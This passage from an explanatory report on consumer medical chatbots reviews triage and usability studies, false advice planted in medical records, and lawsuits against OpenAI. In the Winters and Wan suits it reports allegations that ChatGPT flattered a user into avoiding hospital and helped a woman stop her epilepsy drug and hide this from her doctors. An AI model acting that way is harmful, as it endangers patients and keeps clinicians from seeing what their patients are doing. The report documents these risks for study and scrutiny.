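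In that vignette, the six newer models recommended the emergency department in all 12 answers when given the original prompt and required to answer with a letter. ChatGPT Health had chosen C for the same text. The format cannot explain that difference, so the small model behind ChatGPT Health, or the way OpenAI had configured it, probably contributed.

The retest is less informative about ketoacidosis because the newer models did not receive the variants on which ChatGPT Health made its five errors. All 12 of their answers to the vignette with lab values were correct, but ChatGPT Health had also answered that version correctly. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants without lab values, GPT-5.2 got all of them right and Claude Opus 4.6 got nine right.

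Given these criticisms, the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies has no basis. But the criticisms do not account for its errors on the vignettes that included test results, where 18 of its 32 answers under-triaged the case. Helping people understand such results is one of the main uses OpenAI offers it for.

### What is known about newer models

OpenAI has since replaced the model. Free users of the July version get GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI says is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Paying users can get GPT-5.6 Sol.

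The closest independent evidence comes from a test of ordinary chatbots on 150 questions about breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged seven of them (4.7%). Among the 50 high-risk questions, it under-triaged four, compared with eight for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for xAI's Grok 4.1. These results are much better than the 28 of 32 on asthma, but the two tests used different cases, so the real improvement could be smaller or larger.

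Newer models did not do much better on the full set of 60 vignettes. With the original prompt, the six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested chose an acceptable level in 81.8% of answers, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions. Instructions may help more. When the researchers told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon it must be treated, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%. This result is a reason to try such an instruction, but the researchers ran the experiment only once, so a builder would need to test the instruction before relying on it.

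None of these studies tested Health's distinguishing feature, its connection to medical records and smartwatches. Ramaswamy and colleagues typed all the patient's details into the message, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues used models that weren't connected to anyone's records. OpenAI's own physicians tested the connections, and most public information about them comes from individual users.

### Ten years of Apple Watch data

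In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, connected ChatGPT Health to a decade of his Apple Watch data, which included 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked it for a simple score for his heart health, and it gave him an F. His doctor disagreed, and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably would not pay for a further fitness test. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* reprinted his account as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026).

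Fowler then connected his medical records, which included his blood pressure and cholesterol, and the grade rose to a D. Much of the negative assessment was still based on VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and a watch can only estimate it. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can be too low, by 13% on average. An error of that size would make a true value of 40 millilitres per kilogram per minute appear as about 35.

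An error of that size matters more when a chatbot does not keep track of the user's age and sex, because a VO2 max of 35 is poor for a man of 25 but good for a woman of 65. Fowler found that ChatGPT repeatedly lost this information about him between conversations and sometimes did not use his recent blood tests. When he asked for the grade again, it ranged from F to B.

His recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, though his heart may not have changed at all. A cardiologist who saw a sudden rise on the day he bought a watch would suspect the device. ChatGPT treated the readings as one continuous record, and had earlier advised him to discuss a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate with his doctor. More medical knowledge would not fix this unless the model also had the dates he changed watches or prompted him for them.

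OpenAI said it could not reproduce the large swings in the grade, and that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. The question may be part of the problem, because medicine has no standard A-to-F scale for a decade of heart health, so the model had to invent one each time. But the chatbot could have declined to give a grade, as it declined to answer when Fowler asked at what age he might die. Anthropic's Claude also gave him a grade, which varied between C and B−.

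Fowler found the product useful for drawing charts and for narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts his account with that of a health official's daughter who has a rare disease and had the opposite experience of the chatbot's accuracy. Two people's experiences cannot show how often ChatGPT Health misreads such data, but Fowler's account includes specific faults that a larger test could look for, such as a change of device or a missing age.

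### False advice inside a medical record

A hospital record is usually more reliable than a watch, but its mistakes may be harder for a chatbot to question. Omar, Sorin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the triage study, tested this by planting false medical advice in text and asking language models about it. They published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026.

The false advice appeared in real hospital discharge notes, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. Physicians had added one invented recommendation to each discharge note. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models accepted this as ordinary advice.

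Mount Sinai's press release mentions nine models, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) and other reports on the published paper give 20. Overall, the models accepted the false statement in about 32% of neutrally worded prompts. The rate was close to half for discharge notes and far lower for social media posts. Appealing to an authority raised acceptance. Saying that everyone believed the statement lowered acceptance to about one in eight, perhaps because training has made models less likely to accept that kind of argument.

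The prompts asked the models to identify incorrect or invented information, but someone who asks ChatGPT to summarise a hospital visit gives it no such warning. On the other hand, doctors rarely write advice as wrong as the planted examples, and failing to flag a false line is different from repeating it to a patient. Models with more than 30 billion weights also typically accepted less than 25% of the false statements, while those with fewer than 10 billion accepted over 45% on average. The 32% is therefore a poor estimate for ChatGPT Health, which the study did not test.

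Ordinary mistakes in records are probably harder to catch than the cold milk, because they aren't medically absurd. OpenAI gives the example of a medicine that stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Suppose Anna, the woman with the fluttering heart, stopped taking a blood thinner last year, but her record still lists it. Blood thinners lower the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, so if she asks a connected chatbot whether the fluttering is dangerous, it could reassure her that she is already taking the right medicine to prevent a stroke.

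A chatbot without access to her records would have had to ask which medicines she takes. OpenAI invites users to review their conditions and medicines when they first connect their records, and Anna could correct the list then. If she skips that step and chooses to always allow access, ChatGPT can use the old entry months later without asking her permission again.

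## A randomised trial of lay people using chatbots for medical decisions

Most tests of medical chatbots leave out the patient, who may not know which details matter and has to decide what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK to measure how much the user's involvement changes the outcome.

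### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right action for each. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. Participants got credit for naming at least one condition on the list.

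One group used GPT-4o, another used Meta's open model Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

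| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Participant picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

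People with a chatbot named a relevant condition less often than people without one, and were no better at choosing what to do. The control group's percentages come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, while Bean and colleagues report the difference in naming conditions as an odds ratio of 1.76. The figures agree, since dividing the control group's odds (0.47/0.53) by 1.76 implies that about 33.5% of people in the three chatbot groups combined named a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

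Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the marking. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being marked correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have named more when working alone. But this can't explain why the control group did better, because the researchers marked all participants in the same way. It also doesn't affect the results for choice of action, where everyone gave a single answer.

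### Where the right answer was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of answers when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of participants then named one. So at most about half of the participants whose chatbot named a relevant condition included one in their answer (34.5/68.6 ≈ 0.50), and the share was lower if some participants worked out the answer without the chatbot.

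To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. Participants left important information out of their first message in 16 of these conversations, and mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

These participants were given every symptom in writing, whereas real patients first have to notice their symptoms and recognise that they matter. Anna, the woman with the fluttering heart, for example, never thought to mention her weak hand.

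A small omission can change a chatbot's advice. In one example from Bean and colleagues, two participants asked GPT-4o about the same case of a brain bleed. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue to a brain bleed, but the other symptoms were already worrying, and the chatbot could have asked how the headache began.

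The chatbots made other mistakes. In two conversations, they first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, they focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One chatbot gave a participant in the UK the Australian emergency number.

Even when a chatbot named the right condition, it usually named others too. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

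Several participants asked mainly closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", as Anna did about her fluttering heart. Such a question can lead the chatbot to discuss stress instead of looking for other causes. But participants could sometimes correct a chatbot. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user steered the conversation to the right conclusion.

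### Why a chatbot's accuracy is not its users' accuracy

If a builder improved the model until it named a relevant condition in every scenario, but the same proportion of correct answers was still lost when people used it, the participants' score would rise only from 34.5% to about 36% (34.5/0.949). Better medical knowledge could also improve the conversation itself, but the calculation shows that gaps in the models' medical knowledge caused little of the problem.

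A chatbot's performance when tested alone did not reliably predict how well it would do with users. Llama 3 named relevant conditions most often when tested alone, and Command R+ least often. In conversations with users, Command R+ named them most often, but its users then named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The models' scores on exam questions were no better at predicting users' results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the question set that Ogundoyin and colleagues used to test custom GPTs. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

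Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. It received a scenario, asked one of the three chatbots for help and then answered the same two questions as the participants. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, far better than the real participants.

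A simulation that was too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find difficult. To check this, the researchers fitted a line relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten percentage points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people. The slopes were only 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing an action. For naming conditions they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not predict which scenarios people would get right.

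The simulated patients were probably too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. A model may also be less likely than a person to forget a symptom from a list it has just read, though the study did not test this.

The trial's participants earned £2.25 and were not ill, so they may have taken less care than patients would, but they also did not have to think clearly while frightened or in pain. They described symptoms rather than uploading test results, so the trial's percentages do not apply directly to a chatbot that reads ECGs.

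### Trials with other tools and newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger than the three they tested. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with current models.

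Another randomised trial suggests that a tool's design matters as well as the model's knowledge. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, lay people judged how urgently a case needed care, then judged it again after using either ChatGPT or Ada, an app built to assess symptoms. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after). Ada mainly helped people recognise when they could safely stay at home, whereas ChatGPT made them less likely to do so.

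The participants also often kept their own answers when Ada disagreed. When they started with the right answer and Ada gave them a wrong one, 21 of 29 kept their own. When they started with a wrong answer and Ada gave them the right one, only 63 of 170 changed their minds. Users' own judgement can therefore protect them from a chatbot's mistakes, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice.

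A more recent study involved real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging evidence that a chatbot can collect a history under supervision, but people who consult a chatbot at home have no physician watching. The study also took place at only one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company.

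### Real health conversations in four countries

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied how ChatGPT answers real users' questions. They paid users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories. The 1,252 donors supplied 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health. Software on the donors' computers removed names and other personal details before the upload.

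Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated ChatGPT's messages from 1 (riskiest) to 7 (safest), based on how likely and how serious any harm was and whether the message contained adequate safeguards. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-scoring message, and the researchers counted 3 or below as high-risk. By this measure, the share of health conversations that were high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. The most common score in every country was 7.

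When people asked about their own condition and its care, 40–48% of conversations were high-risk, compared with 8–12% when they asked for general health information. One of the researchers analysed 128 high-risk conversations by hand. Nearly half contained incorrect or harmful advice, and in 44% the chatbot failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. A quarter involved an unsafe diagnosis, which could be based on symptoms, images or lab reports.

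These ratings measure risk, not injuries. No clinician checked the ratings, and the researchers did not find out what the users did next. The researcher who read the 128 conversations found a specific fault in each, but knowing that a conversation was rated high-risk makes a reader more likely to find one. The donors were paid crowdworkers, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men, so the percentages don't describe whole countries.

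Gemini then rated 5,657 of the conversations again, using a summary of any illnesses, medicines or other circumstances the user had revealed in earlier chats. The high-risk share rose by 13–17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations it had first rated acceptable became high-risk. The largest increases were for fitness advice, since heavy lifting is safe for most people but may be dangerous after an operation.

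ChatGPT may not have had access to those earlier chats when it answered, so some of these failures may have come from missing information. The result still matters for custom GPTs, because they cannot see earlier chats. Someone who has told ChatGPT about a stomach ulcer may not think to mention it again to a "blood test expert" the next day.

Newer models may not automatically give safer advice. In the study, the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention longer conversations and newer models refusing less often as possible causes. Longer conversations may explain some of the rise because each conversation is scored by its worst message. If each message independently had a 3% chance of a high-risk rating, 14% of five-message conversations would be high-risk, compared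 with 37% of 15-message conversations.

### Rewriting a report in plain words

Chatbots seem to help more when the user starts with a finished scan report. The model does not have to make the diagnosis, and the user does not have to decide which details to mention.

*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which models rewrote scan reports for patients. On a five-point scale, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 2.16 for the original reports and 4.04 for the rewritten ones. Clinicians found errors in 7.2% of the rewritten reports. The rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, but that figure comes from only two studies.

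In *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand*, Salam, Kravchenko and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 20 fictional heart scan reports three times each. Two radiologists mostly found the results accurate and complete. Their most common complaint was that GPT-4 had misinterpreted medical terms, usually by playing down a finding. In one report, the wall between the heart's main chambers was up to 19 millimetres thick, well above normal. GPT-4 rewrote this as "a bit thick", so a patient might reasonably decide that it could wait.

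People can also feel that they understand a report without understanding it. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 803 people either an original brain scan report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2, then quizzed them. The average score was 5.61 out of 7 with the original and 5.78 with the simplified version. Anxiety was almost the same in both groups.

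That small gain may underestimate the benefit for patients. More than 80% of the participants had a university degree, and the group with the original report already did well on the quiz, which left little room for improvement. But the report was not about the participants' own brains, so the study is weak evidence about how anxious a patient would feel. In *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information*, Pal, Wangmo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 earlier studies of AI-written medical information and found that only three had involved actual patients.

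### What carries over to configured chatbots

A chatbot that only explains scan reports can probably offer much of this benefit, if it does not play down serious findings. A chatbot that reads ECGs is less likely to, because it also depends on the user to send a usable image and mention the right symptoms. Its accuracy on clean ECGs therefore does not show how often its users will make the right decision.

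Users might also be less able to resist an ECG reader's mistakes than participants in the Ada trial were, because those participants had formed their own opinion of a case before they saw any advice. Someone who cannot read an ECG has no opinion of their own about the tracing, though they may still trust their symptoms and see a doctor.

A builder can try to reduce the losses that Bean and colleagues found. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests usually skip the step from a vague worry to a clear description of the problem. It proposes checking whether a chatbot asks key questions first and corrects unsafe plans. A builder could instruct an ECG reader to ask about weakness, chest pain and fainting before it interprets anything, and to state one recommended action at the top of its answer. The builder would still have to test these instructions with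 real users, because the simulated users in the Oxford trial were poor guides to real ones.

Little is known about how people use the medical chatbots now on sale. Halamka and Cerrato write in *Can Patients Trust Chatbots to Manage and Interpret Their Medical Data?* that many branded health chatbots are so new that there is virtually no independent research on them.

A chatbot's name and tone could make matters worse. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, people in experiments said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. A name such as "AI Cardiologist" might weaken that caution. A direct test would give people identical answers under that name and under a plain one, then count how many people followed the incorrect answers in each case. The evidence here is less direct. *Beyond "AI Can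 Make Mistakes"* (2026) examines how risk warnings, rather than names, affect trust in health chatbots, and most of the experiments in the review measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

Two observations from the Oxford trial hint at how tone and trust may matter, although its chatbots had no medical names. Two participants justified their decisions partly by treating the chatbot like a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Bean and colleagues also found that people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though they had named a relevant condition less often.

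## Lawsuits over chatbot medical advice and the question of who is responsible

In at least three lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2026, users or their families blame ChatGPT's medical advice for a death or a life-threatening illness. All three concern ChatGPT, not a chatbot configured by an outside builder, and no court seems to have ruled on any of them by early December. A suit over a custom GPT would raise many of the same arguments, but it would also involve the builder who wrote its instructions and the store that listed it.

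### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July. According to the *Winters Complaint* (2026) from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing him, he began using GPT-4o in June 2024 and later uploaded lab results and X-rays. In February 2025, he asked whether his prostate blood test results fitted his diagnosis. ChatGPT allegedly answered that they were not typical of it and offered to help with a treatment plan, without suggesting that he see a doctor. His lawyers claim that the more he used ChatGPT, the less often it suggested seeing one.

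In June 2025 Winters began having dizzy spells. He typed in his blood pressure readings, and ChatGPT allegedly told him his vital signs were normal. It later told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and that resting in his recliner was the right treatment. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July, hours after ChatGPT had reassured him about a tender groin, he collapsed with large blood clots in both lungs, but survived.

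According to the complaint, Winters's doctors attributed the clots to his lack of movement, but thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If they did, he was already ill before ChatGPT told him to rest, and its main error was missing the illness, though the advice could still have made it worse. OpenAI could also point out that emergency staff examined him after an attack on 8 June and told him he appeared stable. But they saw him only once, and he kept reporting his symptoms to ChatGPT for another five weeks.

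Winters makes eight claims. Two are that OpenAI designed a defective product, and two are that it failed to warn of the product's dangers. Each pair consists of a negligence claim and a strict liability claim, which does not require proof of carelessness. A fifth claim is that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. The other three concern unfair business practices, Altman's personal role in the model's release and a right to mental privacy. The product claims resemble those in earlier suits over suicides, such as the one that McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes. Besides damages, Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse requests for diagnosis and to halt ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

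Parts of the complaint can be challenged. The licensing claim relies partly on a California law that took effect in January 2026, about six months after his collapse. Several claims cite statutes for suing on behalf of someone who has died. The complaint also cites the triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues as showing that ChatGPT Health missed over half of acute emergencies, but that figure came from only two patients' conditions. His lawyers can amend these passages, and the core of his case does not depend on them.

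OpenAI has responded publicly that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

### Wan v. OpenAI and related suits

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old machine learning engineer at Amazon in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT helped her cut her anti-seizure medicine, lamotrigine, from 400 milligrams a day to nothing and hide this from her doctors. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that the suit includes product liability claims. As in Winters's case, the parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

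*Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) cites the family's law firm as saying that the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Such deaths also occur in people who take their medicine, so the parents will have to show that Wan would probably have lived if she had not stopped taking hers. Stopping lamotrigine can bring seizures back, and frequent severe seizures are the main known risk factor for such deaths, which helps the parents' case. The defence could argue that Wan understood the limits of language models better than most users because she worked on machine learning, but that would not settle whether ChatGPT should have written a schedule for stopping the drug.

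The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the Winters suit as reportedly the first to accuse a general-purpose chatbot of harmful medical advice. But the family of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, had already alleged in a May lawsuit that ChatGPT recommended drug doses and combinations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that this suit also alleges unlicensed practice. OpenAI replied that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the chatbot is no substitute for medical care. Replacing a model may weaken the case for a court order against it, but does not address a claim for harm the old model caused.

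The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. Such a case is mainly about what the company told the public, so the state does not have to prove that a particular answer made someone ill.

### What OpenAI's rules forbid

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit providing "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This wording dates from 29 October 2025, when OpenAI merged several sets of rules into one. Some people took it to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied on X that the rule was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. The earlier rules for builders had already banned tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional.

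Winters's lawyers write instead that the old policy prohibited users from giving medical advice to others, and that the new one also prohibits them from receiving it. But the word "provision" applies more naturally to someone who offers advice than to a patient who asks for it. On that reading, a person who asks ChatGPT about their own potassium level breaks no rule, while the builder of a "blood test expert" chatbot probably does. OpenAI's own ChatGPT Health offers to explain lab results, a service that the company's rules appear to forbid builders to offer without a professional involved.

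OpenAI's terms make builders responsible for ensuring that their GPTs follow these rules and suit the people who can open them. The company may remove a GPT at any time, but it removes far fewer than a strict reading of the rules would require. About half of the GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues sampled appeared to break the rules and were still in the store. Users can report a GPT, but someone who believes its incorrect interpretation of a medical result has no reason to.

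### Proving that a misread ECG caused harm

Suppose the chatbot that misread Anna's ECG was a custom GPT made by an anonymous hobbyist. She cancels her appointment on Thursday, has a stroke the following week and sues in California.

She would first have to show that the wrong answer probably caused the stroke. Blood thinners prevent roughly two thirds of strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, so if she was certain to have been taking one in time, it would more likely than not have prevented hers. But if her doctor had only a 70% chance of detecting the irregular rhythm on Thursday and prescribing the drug at once, the chance that keeping the appointment would have prevented the stroke drops to about 47% (0.7 × 0.67), just below the usual standard of proof. Her weak hand could raise that figure considerably, because a doctor who heard about it would probably have sent her to hospital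 that day.

She would also need a record of what happened. The conversation may still be in her account, but by the time an expert tests the GPT, OpenAI could have moved it to another model and the builder could have rewritten its instructions.

### Whether a wrong answer is a product defect

Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The GPT's name would help Anna with the first test, because people expect more of an "ECG expert" than of a general chatbot. To show that the risks outweigh the benefits, she could point to a safer design, such as one that rejects cropped screenshots and asks about signs of a stroke. A single wrong reading would prove little, since cardiologists make mistakes too. The GPT's error rate would be much better evidence, but hardly any custom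 GPTs have published error rates.

A court would also have to decide whether the chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might count as a product. The comparison with an aeronautical chart fits an ECG reader that turns a tracing into a heart rate and rhythm better than it fits a chatbot that discusses diets.

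A more recent ruling also favours Anna. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes that a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in a suit over a teenager's suicide. The defendant was Character.AI, a company whose users create chatbot characters. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Anna would therefore do better to complain that the GPT accepted an unreadable image than that it made a false statement. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

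Strict liability would be easier to apply to OpenAI than to the hobbyist, because it generally covers businesses that supply products, not people who give something away as a pastime. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold through its site. The GPT Store is similar in some ways, and OpenAI also supplies the model that writes the answers, whereas Amazon did not make the battery. But Amazon took payment for the battery, and nobody pays separately for a custom GPT.

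When an app is a wrapper around another company's model, the company that sells the app would be the most obvious defendant, since it chooses the model, sets the price and puts its name on the answers. The model's developer would argue that it supplied only a general-purpose component. Suppliers of sound components usually avoid liability unless they substantially helped build them into the final product. In the Character.AI case, the judge let such a claim against Google proceed because the family alleged that Google had been closely involved. A developer that only sells access to its model to thousands of companies would have a stronger defence.

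### Negligence by the builder or the platform

A negligence claim depends on what a careful person in the defendant's position would have done. The hobbyist could have tested the GPT on a set of ECGs with known diagnoses and told it not to read poor-quality images. If they did neither and called the GPT an expert, Anna has a reasonable case against them. But she might never learn their name, and they probably have neither insurance nor the money to pay for lifelong care.

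The hobbyist could not see users' conversations or stop OpenAI from switching the model. OpenAI controlled both, so it would have a harder time blaming the hobbyist for an error that began after a switch. OpenAI could reply that it cannot test thousands of GPTs for every medical task. That argument is stronger for a GPT with ten conversations than for one featured on the store's front page.

If a court found both OpenAI and the chatbot's builder at fault, California law would let Anna recover all of her economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, from either one. Each would pay only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If the builder could not be traced, OpenAI would pay most of the damages, provided that Anna could prove OpenAI was at fault.

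Winters's licensing claim could make negligence easier to prove. In California, a defendant who breaks a safety law is presumed negligent if the breach caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The defendant must then show that it took reasonable care. The law Winters cites forbids any "person" to practise medicine without a certificate, and his lawyers argue that OpenAI broke this law through ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could object that it supplied software and never examined or agreed to treat anybody. If Winters wins on this point, companies that sell medical wrappers would be at even greater risk, since many advertise the service that the law restricts.

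Hospitals and insurers that offer patients a chatbot face similar risks. *AI in Health Care*, an alert about the Winters case from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, advises both health organisations and developers to review what they tell users and how their systems pass urgent cases to a human.

### Misleading names and descriptions

Naming a chatbot "AI Cardiologist", or advertising 95% accuracy that nobody has measured, could support a lawsuit for misleading marketing even if the chatbot's advice was right. California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are likely to deceive the public. Private plaintiffs can generally obtain only a court order and their money back under this law, so a lawsuit would not pay for Anna's care.

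In the GPT Store, the builder writes each custom GPT's name and OpenAI displays it. Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, might therefore shield OpenAI from a claim about the name alone. It is less likely to shield OpenAI from a claim about the ECG reading, because OpenAI's model generated it. How the law applies to text that a model produced under a builder's instructions remains largely unsettled.

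A wrapper company has no such protection for the marketing it writes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in Canada made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind American courts, but they are unlikely to accept that argument from a company selling blood test readings.

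### Terms of use and ignored warnings

Under OpenAI's terms, users must not treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. The company has already relied on its terms in court. In the suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, described by Bloomberg Government, OpenAI argued that he had broken rules on age, self-harm and bypassing safeguards.

This defence is weaker when a company knows that people routinely ignore the rule. Product law covers uses that a maker can foresee as well as those it approves, and Winters's lawyers cite OpenAI's estimate that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. A builder who names a GPT "Instant Diagnosis AI" would struggle to argue that it was not meant for diagnosis. In California, a business usually cannot avoid strict liability for a physical injury by disclaiming it in a contract.

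Winters's lawyers also argue that ChatGPT's standing warning that it can make mistakes and users should check important information was too small and too general. The warning is weaker still for an ECG, because a lay user can check a reading only by taking it to a professional. A more specific warning, such as "This tool misses about half of irregular rhythms, so see a doctor if you have symptoms," would give Anna a reason to keep her appointment, but the builder would have to test the GPT before writing it.

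If Anna had ignored a clear warning like that, a California court would normally reduce her compensation rather than deny it. For example, if a jury found her 30% at fault for $1 million in losses, she would receive $700,000. Winters would face a similar argument, since people at his church had urged him to go to hospital and his wife is a nurse. His lawyers reply that ChatGPT taught him to discount such advice. If the chat records confirm this, it would be hard to treat his refusal to listen as entirely his own fault.

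### Official action over chatbots that pose as clinicians

In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a tool for creating chatbots on Meta's platforms. Paxton accused both of potentially misleading users, especially children, by presenting chatbots as mental health services. According to his office, some chatbots impersonated licensed professionals and invented qualifications. Meta replied that it labels its chatbots as AI and warns users that the chatbots are not licensed professionals. Character.AI said it adds disclaimers when a user puts a word such as "therapist" or "doctor" in a character's name.

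The inquiry is relevant to custom GPTs because Texas investigated the platforms even though users had created many of the characters. However, it concerned counselling rather than test results, and opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law.

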